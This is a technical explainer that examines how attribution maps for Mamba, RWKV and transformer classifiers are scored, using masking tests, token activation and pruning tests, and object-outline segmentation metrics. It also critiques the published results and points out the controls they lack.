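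The first Mamba paper has scores for three kinds of map built on the S6-only matrix, and for the corresponding maps on DeiT-small, a small vision transformer. Wolf and colleagues added the scores for the full-layer matrix. The last column is the gap between the other two.

| Map | Model and matrix | Positive AUC (lower is better) | Negative AUC (higher is better) | Perturbation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
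| Raw attention | ViM-small, S6-only | 17.268 | 34.025 | 16.8 |
| Raw attention | ViM-small, full-layer | 13.264 | 47.705 | 34.4 |
| Raw attention | DeiT-small | 20.687 | 40.766 | 20.1 |
| Rollout | ViM-small, S6-only | 18.806 | 41.864 | 23.1 |
| Rollout | ViM-small, full-layer | 12.830 | 50.035 | 37.2 |
| Rollout | DeiT-small | 20.594 | 43.525 | 22.9 |
| Attribution | ViM-small, S6-only | 16.619 | 39.632 | 23.0 |
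| Attribution | ViM-small, full-layer | 11.350 | 51.310 | 40.0 |
| Attribution | DeiT-small | 15.351 | 48.089 | 32.7 |

"Attribution" means Mamba-Attribution for ViM-small and Transformer-Attribution for DeiT-small.

On ViM-small, the choice of matrix affects the gap more than the choice of map. Replacing the S6-only matrix with the full-layer one adds between 14 and 18 points to the gap. Switching from the simplest map, raw attention, to the most elaborate, attribution, adds about 6 points with either matrix. Even raw attention with the full-layer matrix has a gap 11 points larger than the best S6-only map. This fits the algebra, since the S6-only matrix leaves out the convolution and the gate.

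Most of the gain is in the negative test. For attribution, the negative AUC improves by 11.7 points and the positive AUC by 5.3. The S6-only map was already fairly good at finding pixels that the classifier needs, but it also ranked many such pixels near the bottom. The full-layer matrix does this less often.

Using only one of the two tests can also give a misleading ranking. Among the S6-only maps, attribution has the best positive score and rollout the worst, so the positive test alone would suggest that the gradients in Mamba-Attribution help. But rollout beats attribution by 2.2 points in the negative test. Their gaps are therefore nearly equal (23.06 for rollout and 23.01 for attribution), and class-specific attribution is no better overall than class-agnostic rollout. With the full-layer matrix, attribution beats rollout in both tests, and its gap is 2.8 points larger.

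A map can do well in one direction and poorly in the other. For example, a classifier may recognise a dog from its head but manage with the body if the head is missing. One map ranks the head first and scatters the body at random among the background pixels. A second ranks the whole dog above the background but doesn't put the head first. The first map does better at the start of the positive test, because the most useful evidence is masked first. In the negative test, masking by the first map removes parts of the dog from the first step, while masking by the second removes the background and leaves the whole dog. The gap gives both kinds of error equal weight by convention, but someone who needs only the few most important pixels may reasonably care more about the positive score.

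These scores don't show which part of the full-layer matrix is responsible for the improvement. The ablations by Wolf and colleagues can't settle this, because for images they scored the reduced matrices against object outlines, not by masking. They observe that the convolution smooths the matrices. Smoothing could raise the masking score for reasons largely unrelated to faithfulness, because masking with a smooth map tends to black out one connected region and leave the rest of the picture intact. Masking with a patchier map damages objects all over the image, including those the map ranks correctly on average. One could check this by smoothing the S6-only maps and rerunning the test.

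The scores are given to three decimals, more than the data support. If the experimenters used all 50,000 images, the choice of images gives each AUC a standard error of at most about 0.2 points, so the difference of 0.05 between the two S6-only gaps is within that error. Differences of 5 or 10 points are far too large to come from the choice of images, but the tables give no error bars and cover only one trained copy of each model.

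Neither set of scores changed meaningfully when the papers appeared at conferences. Ali and colleagues round to two decimals in their 2025 version, which lists two scores 0.01 too high. Rollout for the transformer is 20.60 in the positive test, but the original 20.594 rounds to 20.59. Rollout for Mamba is 41.87 in the negative test, but the original 41.864 rounds to 41.86. The full-layer scores stayed the same to the third decimal.

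### ViM-small against the transformer

Ali and colleagues warn against using the scores in the table to judge whether one model is more explainable than another, because the metrics compare explanation methods applied to the same model. Attribution with the full-layer matrix has a gap of 40.0 on ViM-small, and the transformer's best is 32.7, but this doesn't mean that Mamba is easier to explain. In their 2025 version, they repeat the warning and, in a discussion of language models, call direct comparisons between methods for different architectures "not meaningful". They include the transformer to show that Mamba's maps are about as useful as maps people already rely on. Wolf and colleagues are less careful, and count it as a success that their Mamba maps outscore those for the transformer.

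The warning is justified because an AUC depends on the classifier as well as on the map. Suppose two classifiers are both right 80% of the time, and each has a perfectly faithful map. The first recognises animals only by the head, which fills 10% of the picture. Its accuracy falls to zero at the first step of the positive test, so its AUC is 0. The second can recognise an animal from any one of the head, the body or the legs, each of which fills 10%. Its accuracy is still 80% after the second step and falls to zero at the third, when all three are masked, so its AUC is 12. The second map scores worse only because its classifier is more robust, and the gap is larger than that between any two positive scores in the table.

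This difference disappears when two maps explain the same classifier, because the amount of redundancy, the starting accuracy and the reaction to black pixels are then the same for both. This applies to the comparison of the S6-only matrix with the full-layer matrix.

The gap between the two areas cancels out a constant loss of accuracy but not a proportional one. If black pixels lower a classifier's accuracy by 5 points at every step, whichever pixels are masked, both areas fall by 4 and the gap stays the same. If they instead reduce its accuracy by a fifth at every step, both areas shrink by a fifth, and the gap in the earlier example falls from 32.4 to 25.9 with no change in the map. Some shrinkage of this kind is likely for a fragile model, because accuracy cannot drop below zero.

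Ali and colleagues suspected that ViM-small was fragile in this way. With the S6-only matrix, its scores were lower than the transformer's in both tests, except that its positive score for attribution was 1.3 points higher. Low scores are good in the positive test and bad in the negative one, so a change in map quality wouldn't normally lower both, but a classifier that is disrupted more by black patches would score lower in both.

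The later results make this explanation less convincing, at least for the negative test. With the full-layer matrix, ViM-small scores higher than the transformer in that test for all three kinds of map: 47.7 against 40.8 for raw attention, 50.0 against 43.5 for rollout and 51.3 against 48.1 for attribution. The classifier is the same one that did worse than the transformer in every earlier row, and its sensitivity to black patches depends on the model and the masking, not on the matrix. So most of the earlier deficit probably came from S6-only maps that ranked useful patches too low, although ViM-small may still be more sensitive to black patches than the transformer.

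This argument assumes that the masking was the same in both papers. Wolf and colleagues mark the S6-only scores as results from the earlier paper, and the transformer's scores also match the earlier ones exactly. They evidently reused these numbers and ran the test only for the full-layer maps. A change in the masking or image preparation between the two papers could therefore account for part of the improvement. A large discrepancy seems unlikely because the same researchers did both experiments and describe the same procedure, but running all the maps through one script would remove the doubt.

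A row for random rankings would have helped with both questions by showing how fast each classifier loses accuracy when pixels are masked in random order, and therefore how much of a low positive score is due to the map. Neither paper includes one for images. The existing rows give only rough limits. If every map on ViM-small does better than chance in both directions, the AUC of a random ranking must be between 18.8, the worst positive score, and 34.0, the worst negative score. The same reasoning puts the transformer's between 20.7 and 40.8. These ranges overlap too much to show which classifier is more fragile.

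The S6-only attribution map scores 16.6 in the positive test, which could be anywhere from 2 to 17 points better than chance. The gap is easier to interpret, because a random ranking has an expected gap of zero on any model, and all nine gaps are well above that. But a map that always ranked the central pixels first would probably also get a positive gap without using the classifier, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

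## Scoring a map on text by adding and removing tokens

Text has no equivalent of turning a pixel black, so tests on text use a placeholder token that stands for an unknown word. Ali and colleagues use this token in two tests, activation and pruning, which also appear in the 2022 paper that the Tel Aviv and Berlin researchers wrote together.

Activation starts from a text made up entirely of placeholders. The tester restores the original tokens in order of relevance, highest first, and after each step records the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With a good map, the probability rises early. Pruning starts from the complete text. The tester replaces the least relevant tokens first and records how far the logits have moved. Logits are the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. If $y_0$ stands for the logits of the complete text and $y_{m_t}$ for those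 after $t$ replacements, the error is

$$(y_0 - y_{m_t})^2$$

With a good map, the pruning error stays low until late in the test. The score for each test is the area under its curve. A good map should have a high area under the activation curve (AUAC) and a low area under the pruning error curve (AU-MSE).

### A five-word review

In this example, a map ranks the words of the positive review "Slow start but brilliant ending" in the order brilliant, ending, but, slow, start. The logit for "negative" is fixed at 0, so the probability of "positive" depends only on the logit for "positive". The values below are invented.

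| Words visible | Logit for "positive" | Probability of "positive" | Squared change from the full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 | 2.56 |
| brilliant | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| brilliant ending | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| but brilliant ending | 2.6 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| slow, but brilliant ending | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| all five | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0 |

Activation goes down the table and pruning goes up it. The trapezoid rule with steps of 0.2 gives an activation area of

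$$0.2 \times \left( \tfrac{0.50}{2} + 0.88 + 0.92 + 0.93 + 0.86 + \tfrac{0.83}{2} \right) = 0.85$$

and a pruning error of 0.62.

Suppose another map ranks "slow" second, after "brilliant". The model's logit is 1.2 for "brilliant" and "slow" together, and 1.5 with "ending" added. The activation area drops to 0.80, because "slow" lowers the probability of the correct class as soon as it appears. But the pruning error improves from 0.62 to 0.33, because the model uses "slow" and keeping it visible keeps the output close to the original.

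The two tests therefore differ on words that count against the class. Mamba-Attribution sets negative products to zero, so such a word can rank at the bottom with words that have no effect. For methods with signed scores, the order of pruning also depends on whether the tester sorts by the score or by its absolute value. In a figure caption, Ali and colleagues describe pruning as replacing the words "of least absolute relevance" first, which would leave a strongly negative word in place until late in the test.

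### Two measurements of the same sentences

If a map has no negative scores, activation and pruning run the model on the same sentences in opposite order. For example, restoring the top two of five words gives the same text as replacing the bottom three. The tests differ only in what they record at each step, so good results in both support the map less strongly than good results in both image tests, where the masking starts from opposite ends of the ranking.

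Ali and colleagues' 2025 version labels the activation scores "positive" and the pruning scores "negative". As the terms are used for images, both tests are negative perturbation, because they keep the most relevant tokens and hide the rest, rather than hiding the most relevant tokens first.

A map can score well on both tests by highlighting a token that the prediction didn't need. One review in the first version of the paper calls a film bad four times and ends with the rating "1/10". The Mamba map gives the "1" the highest relevance. If the "1" alone is enough for the model to predict "negative", the map scores well on both tests for keeping it visible. But the model may have relied on the four uses of "bad", in which case it would have given the same answer without the rating. Replacing the "1" first and leaving everything else in place would show whether the prediction needed it.

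The activation test tracks the probability of the correct class, even when the classifier got the review wrong. A faithful map of a wrong prediction ranks the misleading words first, so adding them lowers that probability and the map scores poorly. The pruning test compares the model's output with its original output, so it also works for wrong predictions, as Jacovi and Goldberg require of a faithfulness test.

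The plots also show counts of "words", although the procedure works on tokens. BERT, the transformer in these experiments, splits "fathom" into "fat" and "hom", and each piece has its own relevance score. An intermediate sentence can therefore contain "fat", a different word from the reviewer's "fathom", followed by a placeholder.

### Film reviews with Mamba and BERT

IMDb is a collection of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, with half reserved for testing. Ali and colleagues used it to score Mamba-Attribution on a Mamba classifier and Transformer-Attribution on BERT. They introduce the models as Mamba-160M and BERT-large, but a few lines later name Mamba-130M and link to a BERT-base checkpoint. The links are probably the better guide to what they ran.

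The two classifiers are about equally accurate. Ali and colleagues report that Mamba-Attribution does as well as Transformer-Attribution in both tests, and occasionally better. They plot the results as curves but don't give the areas under them. Each plot also includes a curve for a random order, which the image tests lacked, so readers can see how much better the map does than a random order on that model.

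Ali and colleagues explain that they plot the models separately because the models' logits differ in scale and the models react differently to random changes in the text. Doubling all of a classifier's logits leaves every decision unchanged but multiplies its pruning error by four. So "comparable" here can only mean that each map improves on a random order for its own model, not that the two pruning errors are close.

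Wolf and colleagues repeated the tests with the full-layer matrix on Mamba and added RWKV. They fine-tuned only the last layers of each language model and appended a CLS token to every review. In the recurrent models, the state after the last word contains everything the model has kept from the review, so the CLS token only has to read it. In Mamba, though, $C$ and the gate control this reading, and both depend on the token that reads the state. If the lower layers kept their pre-trained weights, they had never been trained with the CLS token. The CLS token's matrix rows in those layers would then describe how an unfamiliar token reads the state, and the fine-tuned layers would have to use the result. Maps from a classifier with every layer fine-tuned could look different.

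On Mamba, the full-layer matrix gave better areas under the curve than the S6-only matrix in both tests. This agrees with the image results, even though the data here is text and the model reads in only one direction. Wolf and colleagues again show curves without values, so the size of the improvement on IMDb is hard to state.

### The RWKV results

For RWKV, Wolf and colleagues plot three curves per test, one each for their map, the same map without the gate, and a random order. They describe the results as comparable to those for Mamba and BERT, and report that including the gate consistently improves the map.

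The improvement from the gate is consistent with the algebra, where the gate sets each channel's weight in the average. If the map gets worse without the gate, channels that the model had suppressed were probably distorting the average.

This is very little evidence about RWKV. It comes from one 430-million-parameter model on one two-class dataset, and Wolf and colleagues give no error bars or table of areas. They also had no earlier RWKV method to compare with, whereas on Mamba they could show an improvement over the S6-only matrix. Comparing RWKV with Mamba and BERT doesn't solve this problem, because the vertical axes of the pruning plots run to about 10 for RWKV, 12 for Mamba and 28 for BERT, and the models' logits may differ in scale by as much. Their conclusion that the formulation can lead to state-of-the-art attribution "for an entire family of models" goes well beyond this experiment.

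The RWKV ablation is also narrower than the main text suggests. Wolf and colleagues write that its trends are similar to Mamba's, but the plots show only the effect of removing the gate, not the token shift, which is RWKV's counterpart to the convolution.

The checkpoint is labelled RWKV-2, and Wolf and colleagues ran no masking tests on RWKV-5, 6 or 7, which changed the recurrence. RWKV-5 introduced matrix-valued states, RWKV-6 made the decay depend on the input, and RWKV-7 lets each update overwrite part of the existing state. A good map for RWKV-2 is therefore weak evidence about maps for the later versions, which would need their own matrices and tests.

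### Science questions with larger Mamba models

The only text scores with published numbers come from ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. The models answer zero-shot, meaning without training on the task. Ali and colleagues consider this setup closer to real use than a fine-tuned classifier, because it involves large language models and some reasoning.

Wolf and colleagues compare attribution maps from the two matrices on Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters:

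| Model | Test | S6-only | Full-layer | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 1.3B | Activation area (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.934 | 2.1% |
| Mamba 2.8B | Activation area (higher is better) | 0.918 | 0.939 | 2.3% |
| Mamba 1.3B | Pruning error (lower is better) | 1.765 | 1.588 | 10.0% |
| Mamba 2.8B | Pruning error (lower is better) | 1.239 | 1.082 | 12.7% |

The table's caption is wrong about whether higher or lower scores are better in both tests. If it were right, the full-layer matrix would be worse everywhere. The definitions of the tests show the correct directions, and Ali and colleagues state them correctly when they list the S6-only scores in their 2025 paper. The preprint's column headings also wrongly assign both activation columns to the 1.3B model and both pruning columns to the 2.8B model. The conference version has the right headings but the same caption.

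Wolf and colleagues claim gains of "at least 2.2%" for activation and over 10% for pruning. The activation figure is slightly too high for the smaller model and looks more like the average of the two models' gains. The pruning figure is correct, though the smaller model's gain is only 10.03%.

Activation shows smaller percentage gains than pruning mostly because its area can't exceed 1. For the smaller model, the S6-only map falls short of 1 by 0.085 and the full-layer map by 0.066, a 22% reduction in the shortfall. For the larger model, the reduction is 26%. Measured this way, activation improves more than pruning. Since the two tests use the same sentences, it would be odd if one had improved a lot and the other hardly at all.

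The activation areas are surprisingly high for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and no training on the task. When a model picks a wrong answer, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so for the correct answer's probability to average 0.915, the model would have to choose correctly at least 83% of the time, averaged over the whole curve, including the steps where most of the question is missing. The score may cover only questions that the model answers correctly, or it may track the probability of the model's own answer instead of the correct one. The descriptions of the experiment don't make clear whether either is true, or whether the placeholders also replace words in the answer options.

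The published ARC-Easy results also don't include a score for a random order. If a random order had an area of 0.90, a rise from 0.915 to 0.934 would more than double the advantage over chance. If it had an area of 0.50, the same rise would be a small improvement to a map that was already good.

With the same S6-only method, the pruning error is 30% lower for the larger model, a bigger difference than the one between the two matrices. The difference between model sizes doesn't support any conclusion about the maps, because it could reflect better maps, smaller logits or a model that copes better with missing words. Ali and colleagues also tested smaller Mamba-2 models on ARC-Easy and attribute the lower scores there to model size, not to the maps.

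In analyzing how much computation the method needs, Ali and colleagues describe computing only the attention row of the CLS token, or of the last token in the zero-shot experiments, and then combining these rows over channels and layers. This matches the released image code, which appears to store a single row per channel. If they made the text maps in the same way, those maps miss indirect routes too.

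### Replacing a token or deleting it

A recurrent model updates its state for every token it reads, including placeholders. Replacing a word with a placeholder therefore removes the word's content but keeps an update step, in which the placeholder determines how much of the earlier state the model retains. Deleting the word also removes that step.

The three-token example from the construction of the matrix shows how much this can matter. The inputs were 3, 1 and 2, the second token retained 0.5 of the memory, the third retained 0.8, and the final output was 4.8. Suppose a mild placeholder retains 0.9 of the memory, a strong one retains 0.1, and both add 0.2.

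| Treatment of token 2 | Final output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 4.80 | none |
| Contribution removed, forgetting kept | 3.20 | −1.60 |
| Deleted | 4.40 | −0.40 |
| Replaced by the mild placeholder | 4.32 | −0.48 |
| Replaced by the strong placeholder | 2.40 | −2.40 |

The implicit attention matrix assigns token 2 a contribution of 1.6, its weight times its input. This is the effect of removing the token's content while still halving the memory at that step. No test on real text removes content this way. Deleting the token also removes the halving, so more of token 1 remains in memory and makes up for most of the loss. With the strong placeholder, 0.96 of the 2.40 change comes from erasing most of what remained of token 1, which is unrelated to how relevant token 2's content was.

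A map can therefore represent the recurrence exactly and still predict the result of a masking test badly. Some of this mismatch is a real limitation of the map, which leaves out a word's effect in clearing the memory, and the rest depends on the placeholder used in the test.

Long texts make the problem worse. When a tester has restored 10% of a 300-token review, the other 270 tokens are placeholders. In a channel where each placeholder retains 99% of the memory, a word followed by 100 placeholders keeps 37% of its original contribution. With 95% retention, it keeps 0.6%. Words near the end of the review would then have an advantage early in the activation test, regardless of their meaning. The implicit attention weights contain the same kind of decay and may favour late words too, so part of a good score could come from position. Ranking the tokens from last to first would be a useful control,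 more demanding than a random order.

In RWKV-2, a placeholder can't speed up the decay, which is a learned constant, but its key still affects the weighted average. In the earlier RWKV example, three tokens with keys 1, 0 and 0 had weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. If a placeholder with a key of 2 replaces the second token, the weights become 0.14, 0.76 and 0.10, and the placeholder dominates the output. If the tester deletes the second token instead, the first token moves one step closer to the end, and the two remaining weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

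Deletion also has drawbacks, because it shortens the text and puts words next to each other that the writer had kept apart. Removing "but brilliant" from the five-word review leaves "slow start ending", and Mamba's convolution blends each token with up to three before it, so the new neighbours affect each other directly. Since neither treatment is neutral, a ranking of maps that stayed the same under both would be more convincing than a ranking from one alone.

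### Which token counts as unknown

Ali and colleagues describe the placeholder as an "unknown" token, which refers to different things in different models. BERT has a dedicated unknown token in its vocabulary. Mamba's released language models use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, which doesn't need one because it can break any string into bytes. In the usual configuration, its unknown token is set to the marker that ends a document, so a test script that looks up the unknown token would fill the review with end-of-text markers. A script that inserted the word for the placeholder as ordinary text would replace each token with several, making the review longer.

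In training, the end-of-text marker separates unrelated documents, so a model would benefit from learning to clear its memory there. Mamba can do this by using a large step size for the marker, which brings the retained fraction close to zero. The marker would then behave like the strong placeholder in the table. In the activation test, a restored word would have little effect while any marker remained after it, so the score would depend heavily on how a map ranked the last few words.

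The papers don't identify the inserted token, so it is unknown whether this happened in the published tests. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the classifiers respond to it. The S6-only and full-layer matrices were compared on the same model, and presumably with the same placeholder, so neither map has an obvious unfair advantage. But the test may still favor the map that better predicts how Mamba behaves on a text full of document boundaries, instead of the one that better explains how it processes the review. To check, one could measure how much memory the model retains at each placeholder, then repeat the test with a comma or a common word as the placeholder.

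## Scoring a map against object outlines

In every masking test, the model processes an altered input, so the score depends partly on how the model reacts to black pixels or placeholder tokens. Ali and colleagues at Tel Aviv also score their image maps without altering the input. They compare the map for the original photograph with an outline that a person has drawn around the object. They expect an effective explanation method to produce a reasonable segmentation of the foreground, separating the object from the background.

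### From a heat map to a score

The outlines come from the ImageNet-Segmentation dataset. In *ImageNet Auto-annotation with Segmentation Propagation* (2014), Guillaumin, Küttel and Ferrari set out to give ImageNet's photographs masks that mark every pixel as object or background. Their largely automatic method uses images that already have masks to segment similar ones. The test uses only hand-drawn masks, which are far fewer. Li (2022), in *BigDatasetGAN*, reports about 5,000 of them, ten for each of 500 classes. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in their 2021 paper on Transformer-Attribution, count 4,276 images from 445 classes.

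Comparing a map of many shades with a two-valued mask requires a threshold above which a pixel counts as object. Neither Mamba paper gives one. Ali and colleagues' released code has no script for this test, only a link to the later paper's repository. Both papers cite Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) for the evaluation. That paper uses each map's mean as the threshold, so the Mamba papers probably do too.

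Take a picture of 4 by 4 cells in which the object fills the four cells in the middle, shown in bold. A map gives the cells these scores:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.2 & \mathbf{0.9} & \mathbf{0.8} & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & \mathbf{0.7} & \mathbf{0.3} & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mean is 0.31, so three of the four middle cells and two cells in the bottom row count as object. The other middle cell scores 0.3, just below the threshold.

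Pixel accuracy is the share of cells where the thresholded map and the mask agree. Here they agree on three object cells and ten background cells, which gives 13/16, or 81.3%. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of cells that lie in both regions by the number that lie in at least one. For the object this is 3/6, or 50%, and for the background it is 10/13, or 76.9%. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average of the two, 63.5%.

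Other thresholds give the same map very different scores:

| Cells that count as object | Pixel accuracy | IoU, object | IoU, background | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.25 | 87.5 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Above the mean (0.31) | 81.3 | 50.0 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| Above 0.65 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 92.3 | 83.7 |
| None | 75.0 | 0 | 75.0 | 37.5 |

The last row shows why pixel accuracy is a weak measure by itself. A map that marks nothing gets three quarters of this picture's pixels right, because they are background. Neither Mamba paper gives the average share of background in the dataset, so it is hard to tell how much an accuracy of 60 or 70% improves on a blank map.

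Some researchers choose the threshold after seeing the results. *All-pairs Consistency Learning* (Sun, 2023) reports the best mIoU over all background thresholds for maps that locate a class in an image. Under that rule, the example map would score 83.7 instead of 63.5, so two mIoU figures are comparable only if both use the same rule for choosing the threshold.

When the threshold is the mean, the result depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If the top cell had a score of 5.0 instead of 0.9, the ranking would stay the same, but the mean would rise to 0.57 and the cell with 0.5 would no longer count as part of the object. A masking test would give both maps the same result.

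Mean average precision (mAP) needs no threshold. The tester goes through the pixels from the highest score to the lowest and, at each pixel that belongs to the object, calculates what share of the pixels so far belong to it. The average of these shares is high if the object's pixels come first.

### Results with the two matrices

Wolf and colleagues scored the full-layer maps and listed the results beside the S6-only and transformer scores from the first paper. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

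| Map | Model and matrix | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | ViM-small, S6-only | 67.64 | 74.88 | 45.09 |
| Raw attention | ViM-small, full-layer | 67.66 | 80.00 | 47.28 |
| Raw attention | DeiT-small | 59.69 | 77.25 | 36.94 |
| Rollout | ViM-small, S6-only | 71.01 | 80.78 | 51.51 |
| Rollout | ViM-small, full-layer | 76.40 | 83.90 | 58.48 |
| Rollout | DeiT-small | 66.84 | 80.34 | 47.85 |
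| Attribution | ViM-small, S6-only | 74.72 | 81.70 | 54.24 |
| Attribution | ViM-small, full-layer | 79.60 | 86.40 | 62.51 |
| Attribution | DeiT-small | 79.26 | 84.85 | 60.63 |

The full-layer matrix improves every score on ViM-small. It adds 2.2 points of mIoU for raw attention, 7.0 for rollout and 8.3 for attribution, but pixel accuracy for raw attention rises by only 0.02 points. Accuracy can stay the same while mIoU rises if a map gains correct object pixels and loses the same number of correct background pixels. The object is usually the smaller region, so its IoU rises more than the background's falls.

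With the S6-only matrix, Mamba-Attribution scored well below the transformer's version on all three measures, and Ali and colleagues suggested that the method might need further adjustments. The main problem appears to have been the matrix, because when Wolf and colleagues later changed it and kept the attribution procedure, Mamba scored 1.9 mIoU points higher than the transformer. As with masking, this small lead doesn't mean Mamba is more explainable.

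### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of the full-layer matrix matter, Wolf and colleagues left out the activation, the gate or the convolution and repeated the outline test with attribution maps.

| Matrix | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU | Change in mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 79.60 | 86.40 | 62.51 | |
| Without activation | 79.32 | 86.22 | 62.41 | −0.10 |
| Without gate | 75.11 | 80.12 | 55.78 | −6.73 |
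| Without convolution | 70.01 | 78.87 | 50.64 | −11.87 |
| S6 alone | 72.39 | 80.09 | 53.19 | −9.32 |

Removing only the convolution lowers all three measures more than removing all three parts and leaving only S6. If the parts contributed independently, their separate losses would add up to 18.7 points and S6 alone would score 43.8, but it scores 53.2. The last column therefore doesn't show how much each part contributes on its own.

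The gate's effect seems to depend on the convolution. Adding the gate to a matrix that already has the convolution and the activation raises mIoU by 6.7 points, but adding the gate and the activation to S6 alone lowers it by 2.6. One possible reason is that the gate lets a few channels dominate the average, which makes the map rougher than one from hundreds of channels. Without the convolution, the columns also correspond to blends of neighbouring patches, so the gate may amplify some weight that is assigned to the wrong patch. Wolf and colleagues don't test this explanation. They ran five of the eight possible combinations of the three parts. The missing three each add a single part to S6, and the most useful would be S6 with only the convolution.

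S6-only attribution also scores differently in the two tables, with 54.24 in the first and 53.19 in the second, and its pixel accuracy differs by 2.3 points. The first figure comes from the earlier paper, so the difference probably comes from implementation. The 1.05-point gap is about ten times the activation's effect of 0.10 points, which makes that effect too small to trust. The effects of the gate and the convolution are much larger than the gap.

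### Would a blur do as well?

The convolution's smoothing could inflate this score too, because an outline encloses a connected area and smoothing tends to join scattered bright patches into one.

Suppose an object covers the first three of six patches in a row, and the classifier uses only the first and third. A faithful map gives these two a score of 0.9 and the rest zero. With the mean as threshold, the map marks two of the object's three patches and no background, so the object's IoU is 0.67. Averaging each patch's score with those of its immediate neighbours changes the scores to 0.45, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0. The mean is then 0.275, so the map marks the first four patches as object. The IoU rises to 0.75, although the blurred map gives its highest score to a patch that the classifier does not use.

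The convolution mixes neighbouring tokens as part of the model's computation, so a matrix that includes it describes the layer more accurately, and some of the gain may be real. One could separate this from the effect of smoothing by blurring the S6-only map and scoring it again. ViM reads the patches row by row, so its convolution mixes patches only horizontally, except at the row ends. A horizontal blur of about the same width would imitate the convolution, but a vertical blur would not. If the vertical blur raised mIoU by as much, smoothness would be the better explanation.

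Wolf and colleagues report neither kind of blurred control. Running one would take little work, since it needs no new model or masks.

### Agreement with people

The outline test depends on the assumption that a good classifier relies on most of the object and little else. Three other maps of the 4 by 4 picture show what happens when this assumption fails.

A classifier might recognise the animal by the grass in the bottom row. A perfectly faithful map would then mark those four cells and get an mIoU of 25%, less than a blank map. If another classifier uses only the head, which fills one of the four middle cells, its faithful map gets 52.5%. This is less than the 63.5% of the original map, which marked two background cells. A program that always marks the four middle cells gets 100% without running a classifier.

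A map that highlighted the watermark in the Berlin group's ImageNet example would also score lower, even if the model relied on the watermark. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human-supplied labels in tests of faithfulness. An object outline is such a label, so a map's agreement with it is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The program that marks the middle is a realistic comparison, because objects are often near the centre and ViM-small has a related bias. In the version that Ali and colleagues used, the CLS token sits between the seventh and eighth of the 14 rows of patches. The patches nearest to it tend to influence it most, and they form a band across the middle of the picture. A map could therefore gain points from this band whatever the photograph shows. One could measure the effect by averaging the maps of all the images and scoring that average against every mask, but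 neither paper gives such a score.

Wrong predictions create another problem. The instructions for the 2021 transformer code, in the copy on Ecosyste.ms' *ahalev/transformer-explainability*, give a command for running the outline test with a chosen method and a file of masks, but include no setting for the class. If the map explains the model's top class, then for a misclassified photograph it explains the wrong prediction. The mask still marks the object, so a map that correctly shows what misled the model scores lower if the misleading part of the image lies outside the object.

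Training a method to find objects can also raise its score. *Adversarial Normalization* (Choi, 2023) describes ICE, which initially treats every patch as background and learns to predict a class for patches likely to contain the object. With DeiT-small, ICE improved mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation by 3.94% over the best earlier methods. Its maps may also be more faithful, but they would score higher on this test either way because ICE is trained to separate objects from background.

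The test is still of some use for catching gross errors. If the code assigned the scores to the wrong patches, for instance by swapping rows and columns, the maps would probably miss the objects and mIoU would fall. A good score makes such a mistake less likely, and the score doesn't depend on how the model reacts to masked images.

### Where the two tests disagree

With the S6-only matrix, rollout beats attribution by 2.2 points in the negative masking test but trails it by 2.7 points of mIoU. The conflict is mild because the two perturbation gaps are almost equal.

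The masking and outline results conflict more sharply when raw attention with the full-layer matrix is compared to attribution with the S6-only matrix. Raw attention scores better on both masking tests, with a gap of 34 against 23, but worse on all three outline measures, with an mIoU 7.0 points lower.

Across all the outline scores, the choice of map makes more difference than the choice of matrix, whereas the reverse was true in the masking tests. Moving from raw attention to attribution adds 9 points of mIoU with the S6-only matrix and 15 with the full-layer one, while changing the matrix adds between 2 and 8.

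The threshold may explain part of this. In the first paper's examples, Mamba's raw attention highlights the object but also shows activity across the entire image. A threshold at the mean could then include a lot of background even if the object's pixels rank near the top. The mAP scores, which involve no threshold, fit this explanation because full-layer raw attention trails S6-only attribution by only 1.7 points. But it still trails, so the threshold can't explain the whole gap. The classifier may also be using pixels outside the object, or needing only some of those inside it. For a claim about faithfulness, the masking result should count for more, despite its own problems, because it measures the model's behavior.

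A 2026 benchmark of explanation methods for segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, makes this distinction in its scoring. Using Pascal VOC, a second dataset and three pretrained models, it separately measures how much an intervention on the image changes the prediction and how much of a map's credit falls outside the target region. It also tests whether maps stay stable when the input changes slightly. Families of methods that score well on the effect of interventions tend to produce somewhat less stable maps, a trade-off that is hidden when the maps are judged by eye. The benchmark doesn't cover Mamba or RWKV classifiers, but its separate scores would suit them too.

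Using the outlines to mask the photographs first would bring the scoring closer to a test of faithfulness. If the classifier still identifies the object when everything outside the outline is blacked out, but fails when everything inside it is, it probably relied on the object. For those photographs, a map that mostly highlights background is hard to defend. A map that highlights only the head would still lose points unfairly, because the outline doesn't show which part of the object the classifier needed.

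### Maps as training labels

Agreement with outlines is the goal for some uses of heat maps, such as training segmentation models. Drawing masks by hand is slow, so developers of these models often start from photographs whose labels name the objects but don't locate them. They train a classifier on these labels, turn its heat maps into provisional masks, and train the segmentation model on those. The usual heat maps are class activation maps, which show the regions that the classifier treats as relevant to each class. A provisional mask has to cover the object, whether or not the classifier used all of it.

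Wolf and colleagues tried Mamba-Attribution in this role on Pascal VOC 2012, a dataset with masks for 20 kinds of object. They fine-tuned ViM-small and DeiT-small under the same conditions and compared the provisional masks with the real ones:

| Source of the masks | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Class activation maps, DeiT-small | 35.99 |
| Mamba-Attribution, ViM-small | 52.11 |
| ToCo, DeiT-small | 61.10 |

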